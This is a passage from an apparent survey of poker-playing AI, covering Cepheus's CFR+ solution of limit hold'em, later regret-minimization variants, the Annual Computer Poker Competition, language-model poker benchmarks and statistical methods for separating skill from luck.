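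Using the current strategy instead of an average strategy halved the 262 terabytes of memory needed, because the algorithm can compute the current strategy from the regrets whenever needed and does not have to store an average. Compression provided the rest of the savings.

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep more precision than this calculation needed. The team multiplied each regret by a scaling factor and dropped everything after the decimal point. With a factor of 4, for example, a regret of 2.3 becomes 9.2 and the computer stores 9. A smaller factor gives smaller integers, which compress better but are less accurate.

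Tammelin and colleagues tested eleven factors between 0.25 and 64 on the small research game Rhode Island hold'em. With four of them, CFR+ failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. A factor that is too small can even increase memory use, because the run needs more iterations and accumulates larger regrets.

The team also arranged the numbers so that neighboring values would be similar. They sorted the public cards by how many suits could make a flush in each round, then by rank. For each set of public cards, they sorted the private cards by their chance of winning against random hands. The program could then predict each regret from earlier ones and store only the error. For example, if it predicts that each regret equals the one before, it stores 40, 42, 43 and 43 as 40, 2, 1 and 0. CFR+ also leaves many regrets at exactly zero, and long runs of zeros take up almost no space.

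Compression reduced the regrets to about a thirteenth of their size, and they took up 10.9 terabytes on disk, including the overhead of storing many files. Bowling and colleagues report that the average strategy compressed even better, by 28 to 1, and would have added 6 terabytes. The reduction from 262 to 10.9 terabytes therefore came from both compressing the data and storing only the regrets.

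Even 10.9 terabytes was more than the cluster could hold in its working memory, so the program kept the data on disk and decompressed small blocks as it needed them. Because CFR+ updates every value in every iteration, the program could read and write these blocks in order. A sampling algorithm would have had to decompress whole blocks to change a few scattered numbers. The program also loaded data in advance, and using disks added only about 5% to the running time.

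### The 68-day run

The computation ran on 200 machines, each with 24 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and a one-terabyte disk. The team split the game at the end of the flop betting. Because 63 betting sequences reach the turn and there are 1,755 different flops, this produced 63 × 1,755 = 110,565 subgames.

One machine handled the pre-flop and flop betting, and the other 199 shared the subgames, about 556 each. In every iteration, the first machine sent the others the probability that each player would reach each subgame with each possible hand. The other machines updated their regrets and returned the value of each hand, which the first machine used to update the earlier rounds. Tammelin and colleagues reported about two gigabytes of network traffic per iteration, which took a negligible share of the time.

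The team ran 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, averaging 61 minutes each, for a total of 900 core-years of computation. This total includes time spent computing an average strategy that they later discarded, so the result could have taken less time.

### The threshold for "essentially solved"

The final strategy is not an exact equilibrium, so the team needed a standard for when an approximation is good enough. They asked whether a person could ever detect the difference by playing. Their imaginary opponent plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

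200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

This opponent plays the best response to the program and never makes a mistake. Luck still affects the total. The result of one hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and the standard deviation of an average over n hands is 5/√n. A normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its mean one time in twenty. The threshold is therefore:

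1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand, or about 1 mbb/g

Below this level of exploitability, the program has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead after a lifetime of play against its worst possible opponent. With an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, Cepheus would have about a 6% chance. By the same calculation, an opponent could detect the CFR-BR strategy's exploitability of 37 mbb/g after about 49,000 hands, or 20 days of play.

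### Whether "solved" is the right word

Victor Allis, who solved Connect Four in 1988, distinguished three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if its value from the starting position is known. It is weakly solved if someone has also found strategies that achieve this value for both players with reasonable computing resources. It is strongly solved if the value and such strategies are known for every legal position, including those reached only through poor play. In Kuhn poker, the value of −1/18 is an ultra-weak solution, and Kuhn's table of equilibrium strategies is a weak one.

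The concept of a strong solution doesn't apply to poker, because a poker position has no single value. Bowling and colleagues therefore call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved", where "essentially" refers to the 1 mbb/g threshold.

One objection is that an approximate answer is not a solution. A January 2015 blog post, *UofA CPRG Solves Heads-Up Fixed Limit Hold'em*, congratulated the team but noted that Cepheus remained slightly exploitable. The threshold for calling the game solved is also partly a matter of convention. A hundred people pooling their lifetimes of play could detect an exploitability of 0.1 mbb/g, and Cepheus would fail that stricter test. A computer could play the same number of hands in less time.

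The result is still much stronger than a record of winning matches. The best-response calculation shows that no possible opponent, including any not yet built, can win more than 0.986 mbb/g on average over both seats. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is about a tenth of a chip per hand. "Solved" would be misleading if it were taken to mean that the strategy is exact or that it wins as much as possible from weak players. Solving a game in Allis's sense has never required winning as much as possible from weak players.

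The calculation also proves that the dealer has the better seat. Cepheus's strategy as the dealer wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent, and its strategy in the other seat loses at most 89.7 mbb/g on average to any dealer. The value of the game to the dealer must therefore lie between these two figures, both of which are far above zero. They differ by about twice Cepheus's exploitability, because exploitability averages the shortfalls in the two seats.

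### How Cepheus plays

The dealer, who acts last in every round after the flop, has an advantage of nearly 9 big blinds per 100 hands. That is more than a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

Players had long disagreed about whether the dealer should sometimes limp, which means calling instead of raising on the first action. The usual argument against limping is that a raise might make the opponent fold immediately. Cepheus limps only 0.06% of the time, and no more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand.

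In other situations, Cepheus departs from common human play:

- Some strong players make the last allowed raise before the flop, known as capping the betting, with many different hands. As the dealer, Cepheus caps less than 0.01% of the time even with a pair of aces. The hand it caps with most often is a pair of twos, at 0.06%.
- When the dealer raises, Cepheus continues with more hands than most people do.
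- In the same position, it is much more likely than most people to re-raise with a low pair, such as threes or fours.

Bowling and colleagues drew these comparisons with the help of Bryce Paradis, a former professional who specialized in heads-up limit hold'em. They caution that the game may have many equilibria, some of which may involve different play. The figures show that a player who almost never limps can still be nearly unbeatable, but they don't prove that every dealer who limps more often is making a mistake.

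### Games against website visitors

After the announcement, the team put Cepheus on a website where anyone could play it in matches of 100 hands. Over about two years, visitors using 39,564 usernames played 3,564,094 hands. Cepheus won an average of 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g (95% confidence interval). This average is little evidence of how Cepheus plays against strong opponents, since only 7,878 of the usernames completed a match.

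Strong players are hard to identify because the best results are partly due to luck. If researchers ranked players by their results and then reported those same results, the top group would look better than it was. Visitors might also keep playing while ahead and quit when losing.

Bowling and colleagues reduced these problems by ranking the players on one set of hands and measuring them on another. They kept only the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, which together had played 1,765,656. They divided each player's hands into consecutive blocks of four and assigned two hands from each block to a ranking set and two to a test set. Each pair included one hand from each seat. They sorted the players by their results in the ranking set, divided them into five equal tiers, and calculated Cepheus's winnings from the test set alone:

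| Tier of players | Cepheus's winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 225 |
| Second fifth | 195 |
| Middle fifth | 119 |
| Fourth fifth | 106 |
| Highest fifth | 87 |

Good luck in the ranking set could move a player into a higher tier, but it could not improve that tier's test result. If the test hands were spread evenly over the tiers, each figure would have a margin of error of about 23 mbb/g. The differences among the top three tiers could then be mostly noise, but the difference between the lowest and highest tiers would be too large to be mostly noise.

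Even the highest tier lost more than the professional benchmark of 50 mbb/g, and more than any of Alberta's older programs lost to Cepheus. But the visitors were anonymous and each tier contained only about 164 usernames, so these games do not show how much Cepheus would win from professionals. Still, they show that a strategy designed only to avoid losing can win a lot from ordinary players, who lose through their own mistakes even when the opponent doesn't try to exploit them.

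### Discounting early iterations

CFR+ became the standard that new algorithms had to beat. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, found a weakness in how CFR+ handles very bad mistakes. Their example is a player choosing among three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000.

In the first iteration, the player chooses each action with equal probability and loses an average of about 333,333. The first two actions therefore start with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. The player then chooses each of them about half the time, and their regrets change by only about half a point per iteration. Both CFR and CFR+ need 471,407 iterations before they always choose the best action, because they weight the first iteration as heavily as any later one when computing regrets.

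Linear CFR multiplies the regrets from iteration t by t, so early iterations gradually lose influence. It uses the same weights for the average strategy. In this example, it always chooses the best action after 970 iterations. In Brown and Sandholm's tests, linear CFR with the CFR+ reset did worse than either linear CFR or CFR+ alone.

Discounted CFR (DCFR) reduces the old totals less aggressively. In each iteration t, the recommended version multiplies:

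- positive regrets by t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + 1);
- negative regrets by 1/2;
- earlier contributions to the average strategy by (t / (t + 1))².

Halving negative regrets has an effect similar to resetting them to zero, since an action that starts doing well can recover quickly.

Brown and Sandholm compared the algorithms on four no-limit hold'em subgames produced by Libratus and on a small version of the bidding game Goofspiel. DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in all of them, usually by a factor of two or three in the hold'em subgames. In Goofspiel, which probably has no disastrous actions, the two performed about equally well. Linear CFR did best where the pot was small compared with the players' stacks, so that a mistake could cost many times the pot. CFR+ appeared to overtake Linear CFR in very long runs, but researchers usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations.

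Linear weighting also improves CFR with sampling, unlike the other changes in CFR+. Brown and Sandholm applied it to Monte Carlo CFR by reducing the old totals after every ten million visits to game states. This produced better strategies than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR in both river subgames they tested. This matters for full no-limit hold'em, which is too large to solve without sampling.

### Predicting the next regret

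In 2021 Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced predictive CFR+, which predicts that each action's regret in the next iteration will be the same as in the last one, and adds this prediction to Q before choosing a strategy. Suppose two actions have Q values of 3 and 1, and their latest regrets were −1 and +1. CFR+ would choose them with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Adding the predictions makes both values 2, so predictive CFR+ gives each action a probability of 1/2. If the prediction is good, the strategy adjusts one iteration sooner.

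Prediction does not help in every game. Brown and Sandholm had tried a related method that counts the latest iteration twice. It improved linear CFR in the two hold'em subgames with the most costly potential mistakes, but worsened linear CFR in the other two and DCFR in all four. Xu and colleagues report that a later method combining prediction and discounting converged faster in games other than poker.

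Other researchers have looked for algorithms whose current strategy is guaranteed to converge, which would provide a theoretical basis for the shortcut that the Cepheus team used. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, studied a predictive method that adjusts its step size to the accumulated regret. They proved that its current strategy approaches a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, but the proof does not cover poker, which is a sequential game. For a related group of algorithms, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) reports convergence in Kuhn poker to the limits of the computer's numerical precision. The tests also included three matrix games on which regret-matching+ stalls.

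### Neural networks in place of tables

CFR+ still needs a table entry for every action at every information set. In 2019 Noam Brown and colleagues introduced Deep CFR, which trains a neural network to estimate the regrets instead. Their program samples parts of the game, saves the regrets it finds, and trains the network on examples from all past iterations. The network can then estimate regrets at information sets the program has never sampled, based on similar ones.

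This approach works for plain and linear CFR, where the total is a weighted sum of past regrets. It does not work for variants that reset or discount the total, since each new total depends on the previous one. In November 2025 Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by training each new network on the previous network's output. Their method resets any negative estimate to zero, discounts the rest, and adds the regrets from the latest iteration. The program can then discard its old regret samples.

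Xu and colleagues also changed what the network learns. Counterfactual regret includes the probability that the opponent and the cards lead to a particular information set. They left this probability out because it can differ by many orders of magnitude between information sets, which makes the regrets hard for a network to estimate. A separate network estimates the value of each game state, which reduces sampling noise.

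In eight small games, their two algorithms generally approached equilibrium faster than earlier neural methods that learn only from sampled play. They then tested flop hold'em, which ends after the flop betting, against five programs that follow fixed rules:

| Method | Average winnings (chips) |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR, with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM, an earlier neural version of CFR | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
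| Deep discounted CFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
| Deep predictive discounted CFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

Prediction brought no measurable benefit in this test. Xu and colleagues compare the winnings with five chips per hand, a margin that marks a significant difference in skill between professionals, but simple rule-based programs are much weaker opponents than professionals. The results are evidence that the new methods learn faster than the older ones, but they don't show how exploitable the resulting strategies are.

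### Faster hardware and larger games

Much of the recent speedup comes from hardware and programming. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations that can run on a graphics processor. This version was up to four orders of magnitude faster than the CPU versions of CFR in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's general library for game research. The method also works for CFR+, DCFR and predictive variants.

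*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) compares a new program with PokerRL, an open-source program written specifically for poker. On one river subgame with a betting tree of only 93 nodes, the new program reached about seven times lower exploitability in the same time, both with DCFR and with predictive CFR+. Both programs ran the same algorithms, so the difference reflects the quality of the programming. These gains can't be multiplied by the factor of two or three from DCFR to estimate total progress since 2015, because the researchers used different games and baselines. Cepheus already ran specialized code on 4,800 cores, so a speedup over a general-purpose library does not mean that its 68-day run would now be thousands of times faster.

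In November 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* still described limit hold'em as the largest solved imperfect-information game that people play. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 2 × 10^147 times as many information sets, too many for a complete table to be practical even with compression and faster processors. Developers of no-limit programs instead used CFR+ to solve small parts of the game during play.

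## The Annual Computer Poker Competition and the tests that followed it

Exact exploitability figures exist only for limit programs, and only from 2011, so the yearly record of progress consists mostly of matches between programs. Most of these matches took place at the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC), which stopped in 2018. Since then, researchers have often tested new programs against Slumbot, a former entrant, and several groups have begun testing general-purpose language models at poker.

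### How the competition worked

The University of Alberta ran the first competition in 2006 at the annual conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, lists five entrants, all for heads-up limit hold'em. Three were teams from Alberta, Carnegie Mellon University and Monash University in Australia, and two were individual programmers. The 2008 competition had 19 programs from six countries, according to the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*, and its events included heads-up no-limit and six-player limit. By 2010 the competition included three-player limit, and in 2014 it also had a three-player version of Kuhn poker.

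Programs played in duplicate. After each match of 1,000 hands in 2006, they switched seats and replayed the same cards, so that each program played both sides of every deal. The organizers reset every program after each match, which kept them from carrying over what they had learned about an opponent. Each pair played 40,000 hands in the main 2006 event, and 60,000 in limit and 100,000 in no-limit in 2008.

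Entrants submitted their programs, and the organizers ran them on the competition's machines (sixteen in 2006). Limits on time and disk space favored strategies that teams had computed in advance and stored.

### Total winnings and instant runoff

The organizers determined winners in two ways. In one, they added up each program's winnings against all the others. In the other, an instant runoff, they removed the program with the lowest average winnings, recalculated the averages without its matches, and repeated this until one program was left.

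The two methods can disagree. In this invented example, the figures are the row program's winnings in mbb/g:

| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +20 | +50 | +35 |
| B | −20 | – | +400 | +190 |
| C | −50 | −400 | – | −225 |

B has the highest total because it wins so much from C. In a runoff, C goes out first, and A then wins because it beats B. A program does well on total winnings by taking as much as possible from weak players, but to do well in a runoff it needs to avoid losing to strong ones.

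The 2008 no-limit event had only a runoff prize, and its top three programs finished in the exact reverse of their order by total winnings. Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian2 had the highest average, 1.378 small bets per hand, because it won 5.371 per hand from the University of Ballarat's program, which was eliminated first. Tartanian2 had lost to both of the remaining programs, so without that match its average fell to −0.618 and it was eliminated next. Alberta's Hyperborean then beat BluffBot by 0.109 ± 0.046 small bets per hand.

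The 2008 limit competition had one prize for total winnings and another for matches won. Carnegie Mellon's GS4-Beta won the first by averaging 201 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game). It lost to four of its eight opponents but won about 700 mbb/g from each of the two weakest. An equilibrium version of Hyperborean won the second prize by beating all eight of its opponents, though it averaged only 181 mbb/g. One of those wins, over another version of Hyperborean, was by 2 ± 14 mbb/g, so it could have been luck.

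### The winners, 2006 to 2017

Alberta took first place in 26 of the 45 events from 2006 to 2014. Carnegie Mellon's programs, named GS and later Tartanian, were its main university rivals, but independent programmers also won events. The table shows heads-up winners in several of the years:

| Year and game | Most total winnings | Runoff or most matches won |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 limit | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |
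| 2008 limit | GS4-Beta | Hyperborean |
| 2008 no-limit | Tartanian2 (no prize) | Hyperborean |
| 2010 limit | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| 2010 no-limit | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
| 2012 limit | Slumbot | Slumbot |
| 2014 limit | Escabeche | No event |
| 2014 no-limit | Tartanian7 | Tartanian7 |
| 2016 no-limit | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017 no-limit | Intermission | Intermission |

Two individuals, Marv Andersen and David Lin, wrote PULPO and Rockhopper. The University of Alberta (2010) reported that it took three first places that year, including both three-player events. In 2012, Hyperborean won three of the six events and Slumbot won two, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

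The first entrants used different methods. Hyperborean built on the linear programs behind PsOpti, Monash's program came out of research on Bayesian reasoning, and Carnegie Mellon's entry combined automated abstraction with some computation during play. After 2007, most strong teams switched to solving an abstraction with CFR.

Meanwhile, the margins in limit narrowed. In the main event of 2006, Hyperborean beat its three opponents by 51, 407 and 723 mbb/g. In 2008, no match among the top five programs was decided by more than 36 mbb/g, and Rockhopper's margins over its closest rivals in 2010 were smaller still. By 2014 the entrants were so close that the organizers dropped the heads-up limit runoff. The exploitability figures for 2010 had shown that programs could get close results against each other without being close to equilibrium.

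No-limit still had a clear winner in 2014, Tartanian7, which beat every opponent by a statistically significant margin, according to The Robot Report. The University of Alberta's results page marks several programs behind Tartanian7 as too close to separate: Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot in the runoff, and Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot on total winnings. The page also corrects the limit result, because the competition's chair had set the wrong blinds.

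### How the competition ended

The Annual Computer Poker Competition did not hold its main competition in 2015. On the competition's forum, the organizers blamed the AAAI conference's permanent move from summer to winter. They invited entries for three-player Kuhn poker instead.

The next competition took place in January 2016. Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 won on total winnings, and *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) reported that February that it had come third in the runoff. Six months later, Kevin Waugh, one of the organizers, withdrew the runoff result. The organizers had played extra matches to separate the top four programs, but because of a mistake in the shuffling seeds, all of those matches used the same cards. Waugh wrote in *ACPC 2016* (2016) that this left an effective sample size of two. New matches put Baby Tartanian8 first, Slumbot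 second and Act1 third, with statistically significant gaps.

The 2017 competition had 13 no-limit entrants, and its results came out only in November. These selected scores from Waugh (2017), *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, are in mbb/g with 95% confidence intervals. The runoff score is a program's average against only the programs ranked above it.

| Program | Average against all entrants | Place in runoff | Runoff score |
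|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 330 ± 11 | 1 | – |
| PokerBot5 | 327 ± 11 | 5 | −209 ± 11 |
| Feste | 305 ± 11 | 2 | −35 ± 9 |
| HITCZ | 246 ± 13 | 3 | −68 ± 9 |
| Slumbot | 34 ± 13 | 6 | −107 ± 13 |

Waugh was just over 65% confident that Intermission was really ahead of PokerBot5 on total winnings, and he wrote that settling the question would cost too much. He also apologized for the delay and said that running the event within its budget had taken considerable work.

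The 2018 competition was the last. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, name Slumbot as the winner and say the competition ended because its strict computing limits no longer suited programs that work out their strategy during play. They did not run the competition, and they work for a company that now offers a replacement. Waugh's messages suggest that money and the organizers' time were also short. The competition's forum has no announcement of the closure, and its last message is from December 2018.

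### Why the scores cannot track progress

The competition could show which of two programs was better in a given year if the gap was large enough, but it could not measure how much programs improved from year to year, because no fixed opponent took part every year. Entrants changed their programs between competitions, often under the same name. Slumbot came second in the 2016 runoff, sixth in 2017 and first in 2018, but these placings do not show how much of the movement came from Slumbot and how much from its rivals.

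An average over all entrants also depends on how weak the field is. Intermission averaged 330 mbb/g in 2017, several times what a professional aims to win, but the three weakest entrants lost between 350 and 564 mbb/g. Intermission won only 35 mbb/g against Feste, the second-best program in the runoff.

Matches between programs do not always produce a consistent order either. In 2006 BluffBot beat Monash's program by 527 mbb/g, Monash's program beat Teddy by 1,168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 190. The standard errors were between 20 and 43 mbb/g, so luck is very unlikely to explain the cycle. Such cycles make the ranking depend on which programs enter. Without Teddy, BluffBot's average would have been 238 mbb/g instead of 95, and the average for Monash's program would have been −625 instead of −27.

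### Slumbot as a common yardstick

In 2021 Eric Jackson put Slumbot online with an interface that lets other programs play against it. Anyone could then test a program against it, and researchers have reported that several successors of DeepStack beat it.

Slumbot has weaknesses as a standard. It plays a strategy computed in advance from an abstraction, and it lost heavily in the best-response tests described earlier. A program can therefore beat Slumbot by exploiting its particular mistakes without being close to equilibrium. Provost and colleagues add that the interface has no strong method for removing luck from the score, so testers need a great many hands.

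*Implicit Strategic Optimization*, a 2026 paper on language models in poker, gave each of nine models only 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5 averaged −0.73 big blinds per hand, and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, averaged −3.52. In the paper's comparison with Slumbot's own results, the order reversed, with +0.12 for GPT-5 and +2.79 for the small model. If the result of a hand has a standard deviation of ten big blinds, an average over 100 hands has a standard error of one big blind, or 1,000 mbb/g, so differences of this size are weak evidence of a difference in skill.

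Published margins of error aren't always comparable. Wizwand's results page, *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, shows two language models built for poker ahead of Slumbot. It lists PokerGPT at +158 ± 49 mbb/g over 10,000 hands and the model from *SpinGPT* (2025) at +134 ± 129 mbb/g over 30,000. With a third as many hands, PokerGPT's margin of error should be about 1.7 times as wide as SpinGPT's, but it is less than half as wide. Either the testers used different methods or one of the margins is wrong.

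### Language models against each other

General-purpose language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, but most are not trained to play it. Testers describe the hand in text and ask the model for an action. This is slow and expensive, so many of the tests have been small.

*PokerBench* (2025) mostly replaces play with a test of decisions in 11,000 situations that a solver has already worked out. The paper presents this as a substitute for matches of 50,000 hands, and its own match between two models lasted only 1,000 hands. All strategies near equilibrium should choose the same action in each of these situations, so the test can catch plain errors. It can't measure whether a model bluffs at the right rate when equilibrium play mixes two actions.

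In 2025, nine models played 3,799 hands of no-limit over five days in PokerBattle.ai, an online event, and OpenAI's o3 finished first, according to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists final balances that work out to gains of about 483 mbb/g for o3, 443 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 379 for Grok. Assuming a standard deviation of ten big blinds again, each gain has a standard error of about 160 mbb/g, so the order of the top three could easily be luck.

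Rankings from small tests can also depend on how play is scored. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 tournaments with seven models, totaling 1,000 hands. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of nine measures of play, while Grok came first on that average and second in chips.

Larger tests reused cards to reduce the effect of luck. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten, repeating deals with the models in different seats. GPT-5.2 came first. Luck still strongly affected individual games of 100 hands, and the model that won with one seating went out early with another. A model that lost all its chips sat out the rest of the game, and the ratings depend on finishing positions, so they do not translate into winnings per hand.

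The biggest of these tests is on Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle with Google DeepMind. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the platform's poker event in February 2026, along with a televised-style tournament for the top eight models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the separate round robin that produced the ranking. Ten models played heads-up no-limit with stacks of 100 big blinds. Each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands in duplicate, 900,000 in total.

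The competition's programs had usually treated each hand separately, but Game Arena also tests whether models adapt to an opponent. It gives each model the full history of up to 100 hands against the same opponent, including the private cards both players held in hands that ended without a showdown. It instructs the model to play close to equilibrium by default and depart from it to exploit the opponent's habits.

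GPT-5.2 won 466 mbb/g, o3 won 297 and Grok 4 won 271. Each model played 180,000 hands, so a standard deviation of ten big blinds would give a standard error of about 24 mbb/g before any reduction from duplicate play. GPT-5.2's lead of 169 mbb/g is much larger than that, but o3's lead of 26 mbb/g over Grok 4 is about the same size. Like the old competition's averages, these scores depend on the opponents, which included no specialized poker program.

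In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to write poker programs, which then played each other at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best-performing programs. The test measures programming as well as knowledge of poker, and the ranking is again relative to the other entries.

### Language models against a specialized program

GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, offers its own program, GTO Wizard AI, as a fixed opponent. The program combines a neural network trained through self-play with computation during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The company calls it superhuman and the strongest no-limit program. The evidence in its paper is the win over Slumbot rather than a match against professionals.

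Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands with the same blinds and stacks as the ACPC and no outside tools. They adjusted the scores for luck, which they estimate reduces the number of hands needed for the same precision to a tenth. GPT-5.4's hands still cost $1,915 and took 636 hours.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against the same opponent in April and May 2026. The table combines the two papers' results, converted to mbb/g. The margins for the models are one standard error.

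| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −132 ± 25 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Slumbot (2022 match) | −194 ± 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 ± 33 |
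| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Random actions | −2,849 ± 300 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. The differences among the newest models are less certain. GPT-5.4 did 18 mbb/g worse than GPT-5.3, which Li and colleagues describe as a paradox, but the standard error of that gap is about 48 mbb/g, so it may be due to chance.

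Grok 4 came third of ten in Game Arena, but here it scored about the same as a player who folds whenever possible. The tests used different instructions and stack sizes, which may explain part of the difference. A model can also win a lot from other language models through aggressive play that loses to a near-equilibrium opponent.

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. In an example that Li and colleagues repeat, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair.

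Li and colleagues reduced the losses by adding expert advice. Their system, PokerSkill, uses fixed rules to classify the model's hand, the public cards and the betting so far. It then gives the model only the advice written for that situation and a short list of reasonable actions. The rules also limit how much more the model may bet or call with a hand of a given strength. The model makes the final choice, and no solver runs during play.

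With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/g, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 80 ± 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 87 ± 64. Claude Opus 4.7's improvement is not statistically clear because its score with PokerSkill is so imprecise. Using the rules alone and always taking the first action on the list lost 132 ± 19, the same as GPT-5.5 without the rules. GPT-5.5 and the rules therefore did better together than either did alone, but much of their combined skill came from the experts who wrote the rules.

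Because each hand is costly, testers are also tempted to stop as soon as a result looks favorable, which makes them more likely to report a lucky streak as a finding. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines luck adjustment with confidence intervals that stay valid however often a tester checks the score. The paper applied the method to 71,439 hands from 15 runs of language-model agents.

On these figures, the best general-purpose models of spring 2026 were roughly level with Slumbot and clearly behind GTO Wizard AI. The comparison with Slumbot is indirect, since Slumbot's result comes from a match four years earlier. GPT-5.5 lost 62 mbb/g less than Slumbot had, which is within the error. With PokerSkill, the difference grew to 137 mbb/g, about three standard errors. But a program that loses less to a third program may still lose a direct match, as the 2006 cycle showed.

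GTO Wizard AI also does not adjust to its opponent, so it gains nothing when a model chooses between equally good actions at the wrong rates. Provost and colleagues found that the models mixed their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI. When GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop, for example, it nearly always had one of the best hands. An opponent who noticed could fold everything but the strongest hands, so the models are probably much easier to exploit than their scores suggest.

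## Matches against professionals: separating skill from luck

Programs can play each other for millions of hands, but people can manage only thousands, which leaves a lot of room for luck. For limit hold'em between strong players, Johanson gives the same standard deviation that the Cepheus team assumed, about 5,000 mbb/g for one hand. After 4,000 hands, the standard error of the average is:

5,000 / √4,000 ≈ 79 mbb/g

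A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 155 mbb/g. That is three times the 50 mbb/g that a professional aims to win. Narrowing the interval to 50 mbb/g in each direction would take about 38,000 hands.

No-limit results are noisier because a player can lose a whole stack in a single hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand with stacks of 100 big blinds. With that much variation, the same precision takes about 260,000 hands.

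### Duplicate play

In a duplicate match against a program, two people form a team and play the same cards from opposite seats in separate rooms, each against their own copy of the program. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which one player wins $5,000 with a pair of aces against the program's kings, while the player's teammate loses $10,000 with the kings against the program's aces. Together, the two results suggest that the program played the hand better, although the first result alone looks good for the humans.

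Johanson found that the average of the two rooms' results has a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb/g, compared with about 3,500 for the average of two unrelated hands. Duplicate play therefore roughly halves the error, as playing about four times as many hands would. With 4,000 hands in 2,000 pairs, the 95% interval shrinks from ±155 to ±79 mbb/g, which is still wider than a professional's usual edge. Some luck remains because the teammates play differently and the program randomizes its play, so the same cards can lead to different betting in the two rooms.

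### DIVAT: comparing play with a baseline

Researchers can remove more luck from the results by analyzing each hand after the match. Suppose a program in the second seat of Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium strategy. The opponent has the king and bets. The program has the queen and calls, as it should one time in three. It loses two chips on the hand even though it made no mistake.

Billings and Kan introduced DIVAT in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*. DIVAT analyzes hands in hindsight, with both players' cards face up. It estimates what each situation would be worth if both players followed a fixed baseline strategy from there on. Whenever a new card changes that value, DIVAT subtracts the change from the player's winnings.

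Take Kuhn's equilibrium with α set to 0 as the baseline. With the queen against the king, the program would lose one chip on average, while over all deals it would win 1/18 of a chip. The deal therefore cost it 19/18 chips, and DIVAT adds them back:

−2 + 19/18 = −17/18

Over the six equally likely deals, these corrections sum to zero, so they cannot favor either player in the long run. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) showed that the estimate stays unbiased even if the assumptions about how the players behave are wrong, although a poor baseline removes less of the noise.

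DIVAT requires everyone's private cards, including those of players who folded, but not either player's strategy. It also doesn't remove the luck that comes from players randomizing their own actions. In the example, the program still loses almost a chip for a call that was part of perfect play. A later version called MIVAT accepts any estimate of a situation's value, so researchers can learn one from data instead of designing a baseline strategy.

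### Imaginary Observations: scoring every hand the program could have held

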